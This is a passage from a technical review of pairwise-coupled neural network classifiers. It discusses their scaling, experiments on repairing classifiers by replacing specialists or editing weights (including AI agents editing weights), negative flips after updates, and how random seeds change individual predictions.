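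Unlike the specialists of Šuch and colleagues, these outputs could only use features that the network had learned for all classes together. Böken thought training fully separate networks would take too much computation. The results were different for older methods that train a separate classifier for each pair of classes. Across 26 datasets, these pairwise methods had the best average ranks with both support vector machines and random forests, and the method that separates each class from all the rest had the worst.

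Class frequency may matter more than either comparison suggests. *Multi-Classification using One-versus-One Deep Learning Strategy with Joint Probability Estimates* (2023) argues for pairwise training partly on the grounds that training data should be balanced. When all classes are equally common, any two of them form a balanced training set, but one class set against all the others does not.

Chen and Lin, in *Revisiting One-Versus-One and One-Versus-Rest*, tested this on 17 tabular datasets, most of them with some rare classes. (Lin co-invented the Wu-Lin-Weng method.) They kept the same small neural network and changed only the training penalty, which compared classes either in pairs or one against the rest. Overall accuracy was nearly the same with both penalties, at about 85 per cent. Balanced accuracy, which gives every class equal weight however rare, was 1.4 to 2.6 per cent higher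 in relative terms with the pairwise penalty.

That gain may come from the extra weight the pairwise penalty gives rare classes rather than from the pairs. The penalty divides each comparison by the number of examples in its two classes, so comparisons involving rare classes count for more. A one-against-the-rest penalty with extra weight for rare classes might do as well, but Chen and Lin do not report that comparison. Their network also produces a single score per class, so its two-class answers are always IIA restrictions, and it can benefit from pairwise training without having pairwise explicability.

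### Growth with the number of classes

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of classes. A hundred classes need 4,950 specialists, and 1,000 need 499,500. If each specialist were the size of the mini specialists, the system for 1,000 classes would have about 67 billion parameters. The amount of training grows more slowly, because each specialist trains on only two classes, but with 1,000 classes every picture is still used to train 999 networks.

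*Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks for the Better Explainability* calls this the main obstacle to adoption. It recommends pairwise systems where the list of classes changes often, such as in recognising employees by face or voice. When someone leaves, the company can delete that person's specialists. When a hundredth employee joins, it has to train 99 new specialists but can keep the existing 4,851.

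For larger problems, the paper proposes "arboreal" (tree-shaped) coupling. This uses one specialist for each of the $c-1$ links in a tree that connects the $c$ classes, so the number of specialists grows only in proportion to the number of classes. Adding the log-odds along the path between any two classes gives the log-odds between them. The single-column method of Zeng and Zhang corresponds to the simplest tree, with one class at the centre and all the others attached to it.

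There are 100 million ways to connect ten classes in a tree, and the paper warns that choosing a good one may take a lot of work. Errors can also build up along a long path. A more basic drawback is that a tree has no spare comparisons, so its specialists' outputs are always consistent with one another. The matrix therefore always lies on the Bradley-Terry manifold, and its distance from the manifold can't be used to measure sureness.

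### Weighting whole networks by pairs of classes

*Deep Neural Network Ensembles Using Class-vs-Class Weighting* (Fabricius, Such and Tarabek, 2023) combines several complete multi-class networks instead of training specialists. It shares two authors with the earlier Fashion-MNIST experiment. One network may be better at telling cats from dogs and another at telling trucks from buses, so the method learns a separate set of weights for each pair of classes. It uses these weights to merge the networks' two-class predictions, then applies a coupling rule to produce the posterior.

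The most detailed results are in a doctoral thesis from the University of Žilina, *Teória a aplikácie párových ansámblových modelov* (Fabricius, 2023). Fabricius compared the method with averaging the networks' calibrated posteriors, a kind of comparison missing from the Fashion-MNIST experiment. On CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes, the method's two main versions were more accurate than averaging for groups of two, three and four networks. The same was true on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, where the gains reached about two percentage points. Results for the quality of the probabilities were less consistent, and averaging was sometimes better.

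This supports combining networks pair by pair, but not training them on two classes at a time, since every network had learned all the classes together. It also shows that handling many pairs can be practical when each pair requires only a few weights. On ImageNet, fine-tuning the largest network took more than 29 hours, while learning the pairwise weights for five networks took 14 seconds with the faster version. However, combining more than four networks required at least 20 gigabytes of graphics memory.

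Bayes covariant coupling had been better than the Wu-Lin-Weng method for every type of specialist on Fashion-MNIST, but it did slightly worse with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Its accuracy improved when Fabricius limited the calculation to the leading classes. This fits the mathematics of the rule, which gives the direct comparison between two classes less influence as the number of classes grows.

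## Experiments on repairing a classifier without retraining it

To test explicability in development, Šuch and colleagues tried to correct a weakness in one of their base networks without retraining it. They chose the two classes it confused most often, t-shirts and shirts, which accounted for 177 of its errors.

### Replacing one pair of entries

The repair worked as in the earlier three-class example. The researchers replaced the base network's two matrix entries for the pair with a mini specialist's output, then recomputed the posterior with a coupling rule. They made 200 such repairs, all with the same type of specialist, and compared each repaired system's ten-class accuracy with its specialist's accuracy on the pair.

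One specialist can only achieve so much. If it were perfect and the other errors stayed as they were, it would correct 177 errors and raise accuracy from 92.0 to 93.8 per cent. The same calculation for the six pairs on which the size of the specialist made a visible difference gives these ceilings:

| Pair | Errors between the two classes | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| T-shirt and shirt | 177 | 1.8 points |
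| Coat and shirt | 116 | 1.2 points |
| Pullover and shirt | 92 | 0.9 points |
| Pullover and coat | 75 | 0.8 points |
| Dress and shirt | 67 | 0.7 points |
| Dress and coat | 43 | 0.4 points |

Real specialists fall far short of this. In the accuracy experiments, replacing all 45 pairs with specialists as large as the base network raised average accuracy by only about 0.6 points.

The ceiling is also not strict, because the specialist classifies every picture, including pictures of coats, which it was not trained on. The base network mistook 58 shirts for coats. If the specialist strongly favours shirt over t-shirt for one of them, the coupling rule also raises the probability of shirt relative to coat, which may correct the error. The same effect may cause a correctly classified coat to be misclassified as a shirt.

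The repairs could raise ten-class accuracy even when the specialist was worse than the base network at telling t-shirts from shirts. For each coupling rule, Šuch and colleagues fitted a straight line predicting ten-class accuracy from the specialist's accuracy on the pair. The line explained 81 per cent of the variation with the Wu-Lin-Weng method and 46 per cent with the Bayes covariant method. They write that the Bayes covariant method was slightly more accurate overall. Readers cannot check this against the plot, because its caption and the preprint's text assign opposite colours to the two rules.

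They also conclude that the Wu-Lin-Weng method is more efficient at turning a better specialist into a better system, and cite the $R^2$ values as evidence. But $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line, not how steep it is. The values support the conclusion only with an extra assumption. If the specialists varied equally in accuracy under both rules, and the points were equally scattered around both lines, the ratio of the slopes would be

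$$\sqrt{\frac{0.81/0.19}{0.46/0.54}} \approx 2.2$$

Mathematically, the line should be steeper for Wu-Lin-Weng. When t-shirt and shirt are the two leading candidates, the specialist's answer largely determines which one that method chooses, whereas the Bayes covariant method gives the specialist's answer a weight of only one fifth.

### Repair or averaging

A worse specialist can still improve the system. Šuch and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of the two networks combined with pairwise coupling, and say that it confirms coupling recovery on real data. A simpler explanation is that the Bayes covariant method averages the estimates of two networks, giving the specialist's log-odds a weight of one fifth and the base network's a weight of four fifths. Such an average is often more accurate than either network alone, because separately trained networks make many of their errors on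 different pictures. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) compared two copies of a large network that differed only in their starting weights. Each was right on 78.3 per cent of ImageNet pictures, but they differed on 10.4 per cent of them. In another experiment in the paper, averaging about 16 copies of a smaller network, none of them a specialist, reduced its error rate from 30.2 to 26.1 per cent.

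An easy control would show whether specialisation matters. Šuch and colleagues could have replaced the specialist's answer in the matrix with the IIA restriction of one of their 31 other base networks. If a second ten-class network that was equally accurate on the pair produced the same gain, training on two classes would have contributed nothing. Another control would test the coupling rule by keeping the base network's total probability for t-shirt and shirt, and dividing it between them according to a plain average of the two networks' estimates. The researchers report neither control.

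The choice of network and test images may also have helped. The repaired network was slightly less accurate than the average base network (92.0 against 92.3 per cent), so an estimate from almost any other network might have improved it. The researchers also used the same 10,000 images to identify the weak pair and to measure the repair. Reusing the images probably made little difference, because T-shirts and shirts are hard for every network they trained, but a developer should measure the repair on new images.

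Averaging also prevents the repair from correcting errors that the base network makes with great confidence. With probabilities clipped at 0.999, even a fully confident specialist can reverse the base network's choice between the two classes only if the base network gave the right one at least 15 per cent of their combined probability. This assumes that clipping does not affect the other entries.

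A developer may not mind whether the gain comes from repair or averaging. The specialist is small, so it adds some accuracy with little extra computation. The trial therefore supports the practical claim behind explicability in development, that a local addition can reduce errors. It is weaker evidence that the developer had found the faulty part, since adding a second opinion on some other difficult pair might also have helped. The trial also did not test the repair that a fully pairwise system is supposed to allow, replacing one of the 45 specialists with a better one.

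### Rewriting one rule inside the network

It is hard to find the weights that cause a given kind of error, but other researchers have changed how networks classify particular kinds of picture by altering a small part of the networks' weights.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2021), in *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules*, wanted an ImageNet classifier to recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took one photograph of a police van and covered the road with snow texture. At the positions showing the road, they recorded what went into a chosen layer for the snowy version and what came out of it for the original. They then altered the layer so that the snowy input produced the ordinary output. The new weights have the form

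$$W' = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}d)^{\top}$$

Here $d$ is the main direction of the snowy inputs, $C$ summarises the layer's usual inputs, and the method fits $\Lambda$. This is called a rank-one change. It affects an input only to the extent that the input points in one direction, and $C^{-1}$ turns that direction away from patterns common in other pictures.

The edit used only one example, a police van, but it reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle in snow. Training the network further on the same example did not reduce them. In a second test, a paper label reading "iPod" made a classifier mistake household objects for iPods, and one edit corrected all these errors.

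Santurkar and colleagues also ran a larger set of artificial tests, for example giving vehicles wooden wheels. With three examples from one class, editing often reduced errors in other classes by more than 20 percentage points. Further training corrected errors in the class that supplied the examples, but in other classes it usually caused more errors than it fixed. In these tests they considered only settings that lowered ordinary accuracy by at most 0.25 points.

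This repair can help with every class in which the rewritten pattern appears, while a specialist handles only one pair of classes. However, the developer has to know which pattern to rewrite. Snow on a road is easy to identify and add to a photograph, but nobody has identified what makes the Fashion-MNIST network confuse shirts with t-shirts. The developer must also choose which layer to edit. Methods usually edit the last convolutional layer, but *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) found that results vary greatly between layers and that no single layer is always best.

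A simpler option is to retrain only the last layer, which combines the network's features into class scores. Kirichenko and colleagues reported in 2023 that this can correct a network's reliance on irrelevant cues. It works less well when the features are damaged. In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?* (2026), Li, Cai and colleagues planted faults in an object detector and retrained its last layers on 200 labelled images. This recovered 67 per cent of the lost score when the fault was a wrong constant in the final classification layer, but nothing when they had flipped or reordered the filters in earlier layers.

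Kim and Do (2025), in *Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing*, edit one class at a time. They take the average features of a class in the trained network and subtract the average features the same pictures had before the network was trained for the task. The difference, called a class vector, roughly represents what the network learned about the class. Removing it should make the network forget the class. On a dataset of traffic signs, accuracy on the forgotten class fell from 99.6 per cent to zero, while accuracy on the other classes fell only from 99.2 to 98.6 per cent. On two harder datasets, the networks still recognised 14 and 28 per cent of the pictures they were supposed to forget.

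These experiments show that an edit can be confined to one class. Separating two similar classes is a different problem, because shifting all the shirts in one direction does not help the network decide which pictures are shirts.

### Repairs by AI agents

*Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming* (Ropinski and Kranz, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the t-shirt repair. AI agents were asked to edit the weights of image classifiers, in one task to stop a classifier from mistaking one class for another. An agent could measure how the network responded to eight pictures of the confused class and to 64 other pictures whose predictions should not change, but it never saw the pictures. It could run the network up to 20 times, read weights up to 30 times and make up to eight edits, but it could not train the network.

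The researchers also tried to make networks easier to repair. Their "edit-ready" training tests small changes to the last layer and penalises the network when a change fails on new pictures or disturbs other predictions. The table shows the average results for one agent, Claude Opus 5.5.

| Network and dataset | Training | Targeted errors corrected | Other correct answers broken | Change in overall accuracy |
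|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 points |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | Edit-ready | 64% | 2.4% | −1.5 points |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Standard | 62% | 0.4% | −0.2 points |
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | Edit-ready | 74% | 0.5% | −0.2 points |
| ResNet-50, Entity-30 | Standard | 45% | 1.4% | −1.0 points |
| ResNet-50, Entity-30 | Edit-ready | 77% | 3.2% | −2.4 points |

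The agent corrected about half or more of the targeted errors, but overall accuracy fell in every row because correct answers far outnumber the targeted errors. If an edit with the success rates in the first row were applied to the Fashion-MNIST network, it would correct about 56 of the 91 shirts mistaken for t-shirts but break about 118 of the 8,421 correct answers for other classes.

Ropinski and Kranz score the training methods by the share of targeted errors corrected minus the share of other answers broken. Edit-ready training raised the Entity-30 score from 0.44 to 0.74, even though the repaired network lost more than twice as much accuracy. This score makes sense if the targeted error is much more serious than the others, as it might be for a dangerous disease. Otherwise the developer would do better not to repair the network.

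Across all tasks, the agent edited the last layer in 296 of 308 attempts, and typically changed only the scores of the two classes concerned. Such an edit can change how the network uses its existing features, but can't add new ones. A specialist has features of its own, which may be why Šuch and colleagues could improve overall accuracy.

A network can also predict named concepts, such as the colour of a bird's wing, and derive the class from them. A person can then correct a wrong concept and get a new prediction. This fixes the answer for one picture but leaves the fault in place for the next. Ropinski and Kranz tested whether including concept labels in training would make permanent edits work better. With edits made by simple scripts, the score at the end of training rose from 0.36 to 0.55 on a dataset of birds, but stayed at 0.36 on CIFAR-100.

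### Cases that a repair breaks

A negative flip is a picture that the old version of a classifier got right and the new version gets wrong. For $N$ test pictures, the negative flip rate is

$$\text{NFR} = \frac{\text{number of pictures right before and wrong after}}{N}$$

Overall accuracy can hide new errors. When Yan and colleagues trained the same small network twice on ImageNet, the two versions had almost identical error rates (30.2 and 30.3 per cent), but on 6.4 per cent of all pictures the first was right and the second wrong. Replacing AlexNet, a network from 2012, with a far more accurate modern one still introduced new errors on about 3 per cent of pictures.

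Users may notice these new errors more than the improvement. A physician who has learned which scans the old classifier classifies reliably will probably trust the new one on similar scans, including those it now gets wrong. According to *ELODI* (2022), the new network makes some of these errors, called negative flips, with high confidence.

Yan and colleagues trained the new network to imitate the old one's raw scores, with extra weight on pictures that the old one had classified correctly. This reduced negative flips, the pictures that the old network classified correctly and the new one gets wrong, from 6.4 to 2.4 per cent, while the new network's error rate remained about the same. Averaging about 16 networks for each version reduced them further, to 1.7 per cent. Both methods make an update safer, but they require complete retraining, so they don't confine the changes to the errors being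 repaired.

When developers replace one pair of entries, they can calculate in advance the most it can affect other classes. Editing a layer inside the network gives no such guarantee. With the Bayes covariant method, ten classes and clipping at 0.001, changing one entry can multiply the odds of t-shirt or shirt against any third class by at most about four. If the leading class for a picture is bag, and bag is more than four times as probable as either t-shirt or shirt, no specialist for t-shirts and shirts can change the prediction.

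The limit does not protect t-shirts and shirts themselves, or coats that look like shirts. Šuch and colleagues report only overall accuracy, so their results don't show how many pictures each repair broke. A gain of 50 correct answers could mean 50 corrections and no new errors, or 90 corrections and 40 new errors. Santurkar and colleagues' test of their snow edit has the same problem. On 246 test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27 to 91.05 per cent, and they concluded that the edit had made only three images incorrect. But three is the net loss, so if the edit also corrected some of these images, it broke more than three others.

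The side effects that developers find also depend on which cases they test. *ReasonEdit* (2026) edits models that answer questions about pictures, and checks for side effects on 100 random cases that the model had answered correctly and 100 more whose questions closely resemble the edited ones. For a shirt repair, the second group would consist of correctly classified t-shirts, coats and pullovers, and most of the damage would probably be there. Almost any shirt repair would look harmless on a test set of mostly trousers and sneakers. *Uncovering and Mitigating Transient Blindness in Multimodal Model Editing* (2025) argues that poor testing of side effects is the main reason model editing has remained largely an academic exercise.

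An update can damage a classifier without changing its predictions on unaltered pictures. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes updates after which the classifier still labels a picture correctly, but an attacker can change its answer with a small alteration that would not have worked on the old version.

### What a successful repair shows about the fault

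A before-and-after trial shows whether a change reduced errors on the pictures tested. Li and colleagues give reasons for caution about inferring from such a reduction that the developer understood the fault. They damaged trained vision models in ways they knew how to reverse, for example by flipping filters or exchanging two blocks of weights. An AI agent then had to decide whether anything was wrong, explain the fault and repair it. In most trials, the agent was not told whether there was a fault. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80 per cent of the lost score.

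| Agent's diagnosis | Attempts | Successful repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 124 | 115 |
| Partly correct | 25 | 8 |
| Wrong | 13 | 0 |

In this experiment, success was good evidence of at least a partial understanding, but a partial understanding was sometimes enough to succeed. Some models had both inverted colours and a layer with its weights stored in the wrong order. In one type of network, undoing the inversion alone recovered 92 to 97 per cent of the lost score, so the trial counted these models as repaired even though the weights were still in the wrong order.

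Some repairs did not require understanding the fault. After Li and colleagues reversed the sign of one layer's weights, ordinary further training of the whole model recovered 91 per cent of the lost score without anyone having to identify the layer. But further training also lowered the accuracy of fault-free classifiers by 1.9 to 13 points, while the agent left all 21 of the fault-free models it examined unchanged.

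The agent was much less necessary when the possible faults were known in advance. A script that the researchers wrote using what they learned from the agent's solutions repaired 30 of 48 damaged models, compared with 33 for the agent. On five new kinds of fault, the agent repaired all 15 models and the script repaired only four. However, every planted fault was a specific change that an edit could reverse. Nobody damaged the Fashion-MNIST network, so there may be no single change that would make it separate shirts from t-shirts.

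Evidence from language models further weakens the link between repair and understanding. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, studied 652 facts that a language model had learned. They located each fact by scrambling the subject of a sentence, then restoring the model's internal activity one group of layers at a time to see where this brought back the right answer. They also edited the model at various layers to make it give a false answer. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well the edits worked. The evidence about the fact's location explained 1.6 per cent on its own, and added almost nothing once they accounted for the layer.

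An edit can therefore work well even when its location has little to do with where the model stores the information. These edits replaced facts in a language model rather than correcting errors in an image classifier, so the result may not carry over exactly. It still shows that changing a behaviour by editing a part does not prove that the part was responsible for it.

Developers can learn more from a repair by comparing it with repairs that should not fix the same errors. For the t-shirt repair, they could add specialists for other pairs of classes and count how many errors of each kind each specialist removes. If the shirt specialist mainly corrected confusions between shirts and t-shirts, and the coat specialist mainly corrected confusions involving coats, they would have good evidence that each repair was local. They would still not know why the original network confused shirts with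 t-shirts.

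## Experiments on how predictions change when training is repeated

Retraining a classifier with a different random seed can change some of its answers without repairing anything. A system with randomness explicability shows users how much a prediction depends on the seed. Šuch and colleagues proposed a way to estimate this dependence that takes little compute because it needs only two trained systems. Other researchers have measured it directly, in one case by training the same network 60,000 times.

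### Sources of chance in training

The main sources of randomness in training are the starting weights, the order of the training images, and dropout. The base networks of Šuch and colleagues had no dropout layers, so only the first two applied.

Researchers disagree about which source of randomness matters most. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, describes one study in which the starting weights mattered more than the data order, and another that found the opposite. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, found that changing a single bit in the starting weights produced as much variation between networks as using a different seed. Each update depends on the weights left by the previous one, so training magnifies a tiny difference. If so, removing one source of randomness reduces the variation little while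 another remains, which could resolve the disagreement. Jordan confirmed the single-bit result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) compared sources of training randomness on Fashion-MNIST. They trained groups of 100 networks, varying only the starting weights, only the data order, only the dropout, or all three. Average accuracy was about 93 per cent in every group. The share of test images on which at least two networks disagreed was typically below 20 per cent and much the same whichever source varied. On tabular data, where they used a simpler type of network, the starting weights caused the most disagreement.

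A developer who fixes every seed and keeps the same hardware and software can get the same network each time, but that network is still one arbitrary draw from those that training could have produced.

### Noisy labels and random answers

Some doubt about a prediction comes from the input rather than from training. If a picture does not show clearly whether a garment is a shirt or a t-shirt, every copy of a good network might give each class about 50 per cent, and training more copies would not reduce this doubt.

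*JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty by imagining a patient who consults several doctors. The uncertainty is usually called aleatoric if the doctors all say they are too unsure to make a diagnosis, and epistemic if they give confident diagnoses that contradict each other. Training randomness appears as epistemic uncertainty.

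A chatbot can give different answers to the same question, even with the same weights, because the software draws each word at random from the probabilities the model assigns. An ordinary image classifier has no such step, so one trained network always gives the same picture the same posterior. If a language model always chooses the most probable word, this randomness is gone, but a model trained from another seed might still answer differently.

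### Test image 142

Image 142 in the Fashion-MNIST test set shows a t-shirt. Šuch and colleagues gave it to two systems of the same design, each with 45 mini specialists. The first gave t-shirt a probability of 95.3 per cent, and the second gave shirt 98.2 per cent. In the preprint's table, neither system's ten probabilities add up to 1, so some values seem to be in the wrong cells. If we rearrange them so that they do add up, the first system gave shirt 3.6 per cent and the second gave t-shirt 1.6 per cent. A user of only one system would have had no reason to expect the other's answer.

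The researchers recombined these two systems to estimate the effect of chance without training more. Each system fills a pairwise likelihood matrix with 45 independent entries, one per specialist. The researchers took the entry for each pair of classes at random from one system or the other, then applied a coupling rule to the mixed matrix. This gives $2^{45}$ possible classifiers, or about 35 trillion.

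The researchers drew 100 of these classifiers for each coupling rule. The probabilities clustered near 0 and near 1 with the Wu-Lin-Weng method, but were spread fairly evenly from about 0.1 to 0.9 with the Bayes covariant method. They then sorted the Wu-Lin-Weng results by which system supplied the entry for t-shirt against shirt, and found that this entry largely determined which cluster a probability fell into.

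They infer from this one picture that errors are easier to trace under the Wu-Lin-Weng method, but that the Bayes covariant method is likely to be more accurate because it draws on many specialists. The Fashion-MNIST accuracy figures support the second claim, though the differences were at most half a percentage point.

The journal version, *Pairwise Coupling of Convolutional Neural Networks*, concludes that pairwise systems can quantify uncertainty with little computation "when the Bayes covariant coupling method is used". The plots don't justify this preference. Each coupling rule produces a different classifier, and the plots are meant to show how much that classifier's predictions would vary if it were retrained. If a Wu-Lin-Weng system jumps between being nearly certain of t-shirt and nearly certain of shirt when retrained, its plot should show two clusters. An even spread is useful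 only if the predictions of retrained systems would be spread in the same way, even though it looks more like doubt.

### How well recombination imitates retraining

A good argument for the method is that, if all the specialists are trained separately, a system that combines the t-shirt/shirt specialist from one run with the trouser/bag specialist from another is just as likely an outcome of training as either original system. This argument does not extend to ordinary softmax networks. Two of them also provide two matrices, through their IIA restrictions, but no single softmax network could have produced a mixture of those matrices.

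The sample is much smaller than the number $2^{45}$ suggests, because there are still only two versions of each specialist. Suppose that 30 per cent of all t-shirt/shirt specialists would classify a picture as a shirt. Two specialists chosen at random agree with probability $0.7^2 + 0.3^2$, or 58 per cent. When they agree, recombination under the Wu-Lin-Weng method would probably show almost no variation, and the user would wrongly conclude that the prediction was stable. With five versions of the specialist, the probability that all five agree falls to 17 per cent.

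We can work out the average size of this error for the Bayes covariant method. With ten classes, the log-odds of t-shirt against shirt depend on 17 of the 45 entries. The direct comparison has a weight of 2/10, and the 16 comparisons of either class with a third class have weights of 1/10. Suppose that every specialist's log-odds vary independently between trainings, with variance $\sigma^2$. The variance among newly trained systems is then

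$$\frac{4\sigma^2 + 16\sigma^2}{100} = \frac{\sigma^2}{5}$$

Choosing at random between two values $x$ and $y$ gives a variance of $(x-y)^2/4$. When $x$ and $y$ come from separate trainings, this averages $\sigma^2/2$, so recombining two systems gives only half the true variance. Recombining $m$ systems gives, on average, a fraction $1 - 1/m$ of it. With two systems, a developer could correct for this by doubling the measured variance, but only if the specialists vary independently.

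They probably do not, because all 45 specialists in a system took some or all of their starting weights from the same base network. If that network tended to predict shirt for a picture, many of the specialists may have inherited the tendency. Retraining the whole system would replace the base network and shift all of them together, whereas recombination mixes specialists from two base networks and averages out the shared tendency. The true variation would then be even larger.

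A reviewer of the journal version suggested that sharing the weights of the first layers might reduce randomness. Šuch and colleagues called this point "intriguing and likely valid" but did not know how to fix the problem. It should be worst for the micro specialists, which shared two frozen layers. In the type of mini specialist used for image 142, only 446 of the 133,777 parameters stayed fixed during training, so these specialists had more opportunity to diverge.

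The results for image 142 also suggest that recombination can miss much of the variation. The two trained systems gave t-shirt probabilities of 95.3 and about 1.6 per cent, both outside the Bayes covariant samples' range of roughly 10 to 90 per cent. To reproduce the ratio of t-shirt to shirt in one of the original systems, all 17 relevant entries would normally have to come from that system, which happens about once in 131,000 draws. The comparison is inexact because the preprint does not specify which rule produced the two original posteriors, and some of their probabilities are too small to have come from the Bayes covariant method with clipping at 0.001.

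Šuch and colleagues could have tested recombination with almost no extra work, because they had already trained 32 systems of this type. They could have counted how many of the 32 classified image 142 as a t-shirt, and compared the spread of the systems' probabilities with the spread from recombination. Doing the same for all 10,000 test images would have shown whether retrained systems disagree on the images for which recombination gives a wide spread. Neither version of the paper reports such a check.

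The saving in computation is also smaller than it seems. By the researchers' rule of thumb, two mini systems and their base networks take about as much training as four ordinary networks, so a developer could train those four instead and see whether they agree. The journal version mentions two other alternatives, dropout and Bayesian neural networks, but does not compare recombination with either. Leaving dropout on during prediction makes a single network give slightly different answers each time, with no extra training.

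### Training one network 60,000 times

Jordan trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, changing only the random seed. The networks averaged 94.4 per cent accuracy on the 10,000 test images, and the best was only 1.4 percentage points ahead of the worst. Predictions for individual images could vary much more. One image was classified correctly by 36.2 per cent of the networks, and another by 60.7 per cent.

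Overall accuracy was stable because the networks' errors on different images were nearly independent. If they were fully independent, 22.0 per cent of the networks would be expected to get both of these images right, and 21.8 per cent did. A network that gets one image wrong is about as likely as any other to get another image right, so chance differences between networks mostly average out over 10,000 images.

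For the same reason, a seed that does well on a test set is hardly better than any other. Jordan split the test images into two halves and picked the quarter of networks with the highest accuracy on the first half. On the second half, these networks were only 0.02 percentage points more accurate than average. Jordan also derived a formula that separates real differences in quality from luck with a particular test set. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy between runs, in percentage points. For the BERT results, Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of this language model, 1,000 times each, to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning.

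| Training | On the test set | Estimated real difference in quality |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 passes over the data | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 0.15 | 0.03 |
| BERT, smaller version | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT, larger version | 2.24 | 2.08 |

The choice of seed mattered a lot for the larger BERT and the briefly trained image networks. Real differences also grew when the test images were unlike the training images. Networks trained on ImageNet photographs differed by 0.03 points on ordinary test photographs and by 0.26 points on sketches of the same kinds of object. Differences may grow in a similar way when a hospital uses a classifier on scans from a new machine.

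For tasks with two classes, Jordan showed that if all the networks are equally good, the variance of their test accuracy is about

$$\frac{\text{error rate}}{2n}$$

where $n$ is the number of test images. The Fashion-MNIST test set has 2,000 t-shirts and shirts, and the base network's error rate on them is roughly 9 per cent. This gives a standard deviation of about half a percentage point between equally good specialists. The 200 specialists in the t-shirt repair trial may therefore have differed largely by luck. Šuch and colleagues measured the repaired systems on the same pictures, so a lucky specialist would also have made its system look better.

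### What the votes of retrained networks mean

Jordan's formula relies on a regularity that Jiang and colleagues discovered in 2021. The share of retrained networks that choose a class is roughly the probability that the class is correct. If 30 to 40 per cent of the networks classify each picture in some group as a cat, then about 30 to 40 per cent of those pictures show cats. So if 20 of the 32 systems had classified image 142 as a t-shirt, a user could have estimated the probability of a t-shirt at about 60 per cent, which would have been a much better guide than either system's near-certainty.

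The same regularity gives a rough estimate of how many predictions depend on the seed. Suppose that a share $q_c$ of the networks choose class $c$ for a picture. Two networks chosen at random disagree about it with probability

$$1 - \sum_c q_c^2$$

If $q_c$ is also the probability that $c$ is correct, the probability that two randomly chosen networks disagree equals the probability that a single network is wrong. The systems in the image 142 example had an average error rate of 7.4 per cent with Bayes covariant coupling, which suggests that two of them would disagree on about 740 of the 10,000 test images. This is only approximate, and the rule can fail badly. The two ImageNet networks that Yan and colleagues compared disagreed on less than half as many pictures as each got wrong.

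Retraining on the same data also doesn't show how predictions depend on which examples happened to be collected. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) points out that the same procedure would have produced a different, equally possible model from a different sample. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) demonstrates this in a simulation with two overlapping classes. Ten thousand decision trees trained on the same 8,000 examples behaved similarly even where the classes overlapped, so they gave little sign that predictions there were unreliable. The trees disagreed much more clearly when each was trained on its own newly drawn examples. Agreement among retrained networks may therefore only mean that they learned the same chance patterns in their shared data.

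### When chance decides about a person

Researchers call it predictive multiplicity when equally accurate models make conflicting predictions about the same individual. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured it on five kinds of medical image with four network designs. For each combination, they trained 50 networks that differed only in the random starting weights of the last layer. All other layers started from the same ImageNet-trained weights.

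The prediction depended on the random seed for 1.2 per cent of blood cell images with one network design, and for half of the breast ultrasound images with another. The ultrasound result is an extreme case, because there were only 546 training images and 156 test images, but many hospitals have datasets of that size. Larger networks gave more stable predictions when they were also more accurate, but otherwise size had little effect on stability.

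Lockfisch and colleagues conclude that choosing one network as the best is arbitrary, because their test detected almost no differences in accuracy between the networks. They acknowledge that this test was conservative, and they found more differences when they compared the networks image by image. For one design on abdominal CT scans, only 12 per cent of the other networks were statistically indistinguishable from the best one on the test images. But they had picked the best of 50 by its score on those same images, which exaggerates its lead, so a fair comparison would need new scans.

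Randomness in training can also affect conclusions about groups. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites a finding by Ganesh and colleagues that measures of fairness between groups vary substantially from one training run to the next. An auditor who tests a single network might therefore approve a method that would have failed with another seed. The paper also cites Cooper and colleagues, who found that apparently fair results were misleading once they accounted for how arbitrary the individual decisions were.

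It is debatable whether an arbitrary error is worse than any other. Lockfisch and colleagues discuss Creel and Hellman's argument that an isolated arbitrary decision is not wrong in itself unless the person has some other right to a non-arbitrary one. Variation may also help people. If every employer used the same network, it could shut the same applicant out of every job, whereas differently trained networks would give that applicant another chance. Lockfisch and colleagues reply that patients do have such rights, including informed consent and consistent treatment based on evidence. This seems persuasive for a diagnosis, because the fact that training with another seed would have changed the answer doesn't help the patient unless someone knows about the disagreement and looks into it.

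### Averaging several networks

The standard way to use the disagreement is a deep ensemble, which averages the posteriors of several networks trained from different seeds. In the image 142 example, averaging the two systems would give t-shirt about 48 per cent and shirt 51 per cent, so the ensemble would still be wrong but would no longer be confident.

The average doesn't show why the prediction is uncertain. Two networks that both gave each class 50 per cent would produce nearly the same result, so the user could not tell an ambiguous picture from a disagreement between networks. A system with randomness explicability would have to report the individual predictions, or some measure of their spread, alongside the average.

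Heiss and colleagues also warn that the amount of disagreement depends on training settings, such as the batch size and learning rate, which developers usually choose for other reasons. The spread may therefore be too wide or too narrow. They correct it with two constants. If $f_m$ is the list of raw scores from network $m$, and $\bar f$ is the average over all $M$ networks, the adjusted posterior is

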